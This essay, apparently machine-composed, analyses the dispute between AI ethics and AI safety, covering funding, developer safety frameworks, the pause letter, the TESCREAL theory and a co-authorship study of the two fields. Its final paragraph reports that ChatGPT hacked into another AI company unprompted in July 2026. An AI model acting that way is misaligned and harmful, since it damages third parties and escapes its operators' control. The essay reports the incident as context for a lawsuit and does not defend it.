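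Announcements from the next two years support the same conclusion. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, launched a joint five-year, $500 million initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, well above the $63.6 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024.

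The comparison overstates funding for AI ethics, though. The initiative's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, so some of the money will go to schools and artists rather than research on biased algorithms. Much of it will also pass through the foundations' own programmes, and the announcement doesn't separate new money from grants they would have made anyway.

The grants from the initiative's shared fund are much smaller. In May 2026 DAIR, the AI Now Institute and several other organisations received $500,000 each, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Another $3 million went to a programme led by Data & Society that will host library discussions on how people's communities should use AI. In September Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for a further $10 million for community-led projects in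 education, work and the arts.

OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits through the similarly named People-First AI Fund, far more than Humanity AI's shared fund has given so far. The grants are unrestricted, but their stated purpose is mainly to help local charities, arts groups and newsrooms explore how AI could strengthen their work, so they shouldn't be counted as money for research on AI's harms.

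There is no sign that private funding for AI ethics has collapsed, and there probably wasn't much private money to divert. Effective altruists who give to AI safety would probably have given to their other causes if they had never heard of AI risk, and few would have given to Gebru's institute. Government money is easier to divert, because a ministry that pays scientists to find out whether a model can help make a bioweapon could have paid them to examine welfare algorithms instead.

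### Research agendas and official rules

Gebru wrote about research agendas and their funding, whereas Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of people who had just read headlines. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) conclude that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. An institution can change its priorities without a change in public opinion. Regulators have limited staff and summits have limited time, and the officials who allocate both may listen to only a few advisers.

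Critics have a good example in the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The organisers explained that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. That is reasonable if those other bodies do deal with those problems. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) argues that influential international initiatives have instead left a "visibility gap", in which officials discuss hypothetical dangers and overlook harms that researchers have already documented.

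The critics' strongest evidence is in the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, which list the model abilities that would oblige a developer to add safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or hiring, although Nvidia and Cohere include some discriminatory harms. The frameworks influence which tests developers build, and those tests influence what research gets funded and published. A few dozen people could set these priorities without changing anyone else's mind about which harms are worse.

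Published research gives a more mixed picture. The same study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. Safety therefore overtook ethics without shrinking it, and gained share mostly from the rest of machine learning. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% by 2025. Some of the newcomers who chose safety might otherwise have chosen ethics, but publication counts can't show how many.

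The safety papers also had little to do with extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 published over the six years dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Far more were about interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, all of which AI companies have commercial reasons to want. But only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, which count most work on social bias as ethics.

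Official documents show a similar imbalance, but fear of extinction doesn't obviously explain it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents, enacted and proposed, and found more coverage of security, robustness and governance failures than of most social, economic and environmental risks. But security and robustness are ordinary engineering concerns, and newer dangers, such as those from many AI systems interacting, also received little coverage. The sample mostly excludes general laws, such as those against discrimination, so it probably understates people's protection against present harms.

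At the Paris summit in early 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the change because it left more time for urgent problems. The change also allows a rough test. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle to addressing present harms, governments should have made faster progress on them afterwards. More than a year later, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) still described human harms as under-addressed, and found that only 18% of countries required disclosure of the AI systems their governments use. The interval is short, but these findings suggest that governments have other reasons for neglecting present harms, perhaps including a reluctance to burden an industry they hope to attract.

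## How did safety researchers respond, and what became of the split with AI ethics?

Safety researchers have written a good deal about the distraction argument, but little of it answers Gebru directly, and replies to the op-ed by prominent members of the field are hard to find. Price, Brauner and Chan, and Swoboda and colleagues wrote later and addressed the general argument. The most direct responses came from users of the Effective Altruism Forum, who were debating how to answer her before Wired published the op-ed.

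### Engage or stand firm?

Gebru had criticised AI safety and longtermism in a series of tweets that quoted an essay by Torres. One forum user asked for a kind and thoughtful reply, and warned that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. A fellow effective altruist replied on Twitter that of course people should also work on the harms technology causes now. Another commenter thought this conceded too much. They thought there were strong arguments that critics overstated those harms, and would have been very surprised if a credible cost-benefit analysis ranked them above poverty, factory farming or existential risk. They also doubted concessions would ever convince Gebru, and preferred a polite but firm defence.

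The firmer commenter was more candid about how effective altruists set priorities, since they can accept that biased software hurts people and still spend their money elsewhere. Telling Gebru that her concerns are valid doesn't answer her objection to who sets the priorities.

Some commenters complained that critics attack a view few longtermists hold, that a minuscule cut in extinction risk matters more than lifting a billion people out of poverty. One added that people who care only about those alive today still have a strong reason to work on AI safety. That is a fair reply to attacks on longtermism, provided a catastrophe is reasonably likely within living people's lifetimes.

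In another discussion, a user suggested that researchers like Gebru should be natural allies of effective altruists. The user wanted the movement to support her and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had also dismissed from its AI ethics team, arguing that their treatment showed the danger of leaving powerful technology to a few unaccountable companies. The user also wondered whether Gebru had already made up her mind, in which case a reply might do more good if written for onlookers.

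One commenter responded that Gebru was wrong to think investors' interests had captured safety research, and that the best way to disprove it was to work on the problems she raised, such as the energy used to train models, propaganda, exploited data workers and lost jobs. They added that they would not miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use. Work on those problems might earn some goodwill, but it wouldn't disprove a claim about who funds safety research and what the funders want.

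### The pause letter

The two fields clashed more publicly in March 2023 over the Future of Life Institute's letter, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's listed authors, objected within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which their paper had also proposed. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

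DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traced the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and called on regulators to secure transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. A pause in training would have done little for any of these, because companies could have gone on selling the models they already had. It would not have helped someone wrongly refused a loan by an existing system, for example.

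Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, also asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a good question because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing power it took to train. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

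Both sides supported watermarking, though for different reasons, and could have campaigned for it together. A joint campaign for the pause would have been harder because they disagreed about the letter's warning of more powerful systems. The signatories saw that warning as the main reason to pause, while Gebru and her co-authors thought it advertised the products of the companies they wanted to restrain.

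### From one movement to seven

In 2024 Gebru and Torres set out their theory of TESCREAL in a paper for First Monday. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share an interest in transforming humanity through technology, settling space or creating superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to improve how they reason and make decisions.

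The op-ed accused one movement of steering AI research, whereas the paper tries to explain why anyone set out to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They believe this results in technology that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers use the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

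Intellectual ancestry alone can't establish this. Karl Pearson and other eugenicists founded much of modern statistics, and researchers now use statistics to detect discrimination. Gebru and Torres also need to show that people building AGI hold such attitudes today, and that these attitudes explain the harms. Gebru's study of face-analysis software suggests a simpler explanation for some of the harms. A product can fail on darker-skinned women because its makers trained and tested it on too few pictures of them, whatever those makers believe about the far future.

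The paper makes a practical proposal that doesn't depend on the history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a supposedly all-knowing machine. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything, but the makers of a speech recogniser for one language can list what it has to do, test it on speakers with different accents and say when people shouldn't rely on it.

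Many people who fear extinction could support this proposal, since a program that only transcribes speech is unlikely to escape human control. But a system with a defined task can still do harm. Predictive policing, a standard example of a present harm, has a fairly well-defined task. The proposal would also require companies to give up the commercial advantage of selling one model for thousands of uses.

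### Does the label fit?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the acronym groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky expects AGI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present knowledge, and wants to pause AI research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Gebru and Torres count both men as TESCREALists.

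Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, grants that the label can help outsiders see shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But someone who accepts one of the seven ideologies need not accept the others. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

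DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, presents Torres's conclusion in a similar case, that effective altruism and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if that is true, a government deciding whether to allow the next model needs to know that effective altruists would stop it and effective accelerationists would speed it up.

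In a weaker version of the theory, which is easier to defend, the ideologies mattered mainly to the founders and early funders, and later employees came for the salary or the research. This version fits Torres's account of DeepMind. Globaia, which has produced a simplified guide to the paper, notes that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views. If this version is right, the beliefs of today's staff are poor evidence for or against the theory.

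Brennan responds mostly to Torres, who has written more on the subject, and doesn't discuss the eugenics claim or the proposal to build systems for defined tasks. The essay's most useful argument is that Torres and the longtermists both care about future people and differ mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is a persuasive explanation of why they prioritize different dangers, but it leaves out Gebru's complaint about who has power over the technology. Two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether a handful of companies should be building AGI.

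These disagreements don't divide people neatly into two camps or place them on a single line from AI ethics to AI safety. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and on that question is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is. But Yudkowsky shares more of Andreessen's expectations about what AI will become than Gebru does.

### Measuring the divide

The best-known attempt to measure the split is *Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who cite Gebru's op-ed as a source for the distraction argument. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

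Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Their definitions make that reading doubtful. A "pure" safety paper matches only safety keywords, a pure ethics paper matches only ethics keywords, and the same rule applies to an author's combined papers. Co-authors share at least one paper and therefore its keywords, so a pure safety author cannot have written with a pure ethics author. If the study had counted only pure authors, it would have found no collaboration between the fields.

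The calculation seems to have assigned people with mixed records to either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These figures match the 83.1% exactly if the calculation put every author into one of the two groups. In that case, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between the fields.

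Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record of safety and ethics, 27% were purely safety and 22% purely ethics. One keyword from the other field is enough for a mixed record, so this doesn't mean that half of these researchers are trying to unite the fields. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Still, the largest group of authors has touched on both subjects, which suggests that the two communities aren't sealed off from each other.

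The 83.1% figure is still well above the roughly half expected if these authors chose partners at random. But some of the excess comes from the method, because a paper two people write together helps determine both their labels, which makes the labels more likely to match.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. To test this, they looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. They then shuffled the field labels among the authors, without changing who had worked with whom, and repeated the search.

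| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the chains, but they would carry 52.9% even if people's fields had nothing to do with their choice of co-authors, because a few prolific people hold most research networks together. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1% fell to zero. They present this as a sign of how fragile the links are, but the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

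The last row of the table is better evidence of a split. Safety and ethics researchers were about a fifth less likely than chance would predict to be within five steps of each other. The gap between the fields is real but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

The study also provides little evidence about the dispute in Gebru's op-ed. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, and many of the people it counts as safety researchers may have no opinion about longtermism. Co-authorship doesn't show who reads or learns from whom.

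### Why the fields stay apart

Some of the separation has little to do with ideology. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, they tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. People who expect AGI within two years also have little patience for conference reviews that take three months.

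These habits cut safety researchers off from computer science as well as from AI ethics. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This suggests that extinction is not the only thing dividing safety from ethics, since the safety community also gets on badly with academics who have no stake in that argument.

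Roytburg and Miller make three proposals for closing the gap. The first is a shared test that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into breaking its rules) and treating different groups fairly. The second is joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. The third is to exchange methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability to find the source of a model's bias, and safety researchers could borrow ways of consulting the public when deciding which values a model should follow.

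Exchanging methods looks the most promising, because each side would gain something without having to agree about extinction. A joint test could help with technical work, but it assumes somebody will build the model, and Gebru often questions whether anyone should. Redefining AI safety to include every harm from AI would let everyone say they work on it, but they would also still disagree about whether to pursue AGI.

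In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that its funding should come from somewhere other than corporations or the military. Her example of good practice was Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving languages. This is also the kind of defined task that she and Torres recommend.

### New alliances and old arguments in 2026

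Gebru has not softened her view of extinction warnings. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she argued that technology executives market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. A month earlier, Lennard (2026) had repeated the distraction argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centres and military AI as the harms that talk of an apocalypse leaves out.

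In November Gebru told the journalist Gil Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she had asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She thinks such warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if they don't. She also linked the warnings to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, and then said the companies were using the same warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation is hard to test because it covers both outcomes. It would be more convincing if she could say what a company that sincerely feared its own product would do differently.

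A lawsuit filed a week later combined some of the two sides' concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. As evidence, they cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) includes bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

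In a passage Swenson quotes, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of an "unlawful path to disaster", although Congress has not yet regulated the technology. Holding companies to existing law is close to what Gebru has asked for, since she accuses executives of trying to avoid liability under it. But the plaintiffs treat the extinction warnings as admissions. If the warnings are advertising, as Gebru argues, this part of the plaintiffs' evidence is weaker than it seems.

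The cyberattacks belong less clearly to either field. Swenson reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company without anyone telling it to. A victim of such an attack has reason to want help from both safety researchers, who have long warned about systems that act outside human control, and ethics researchers, who have long insisted that companies answer for the damage their products do.
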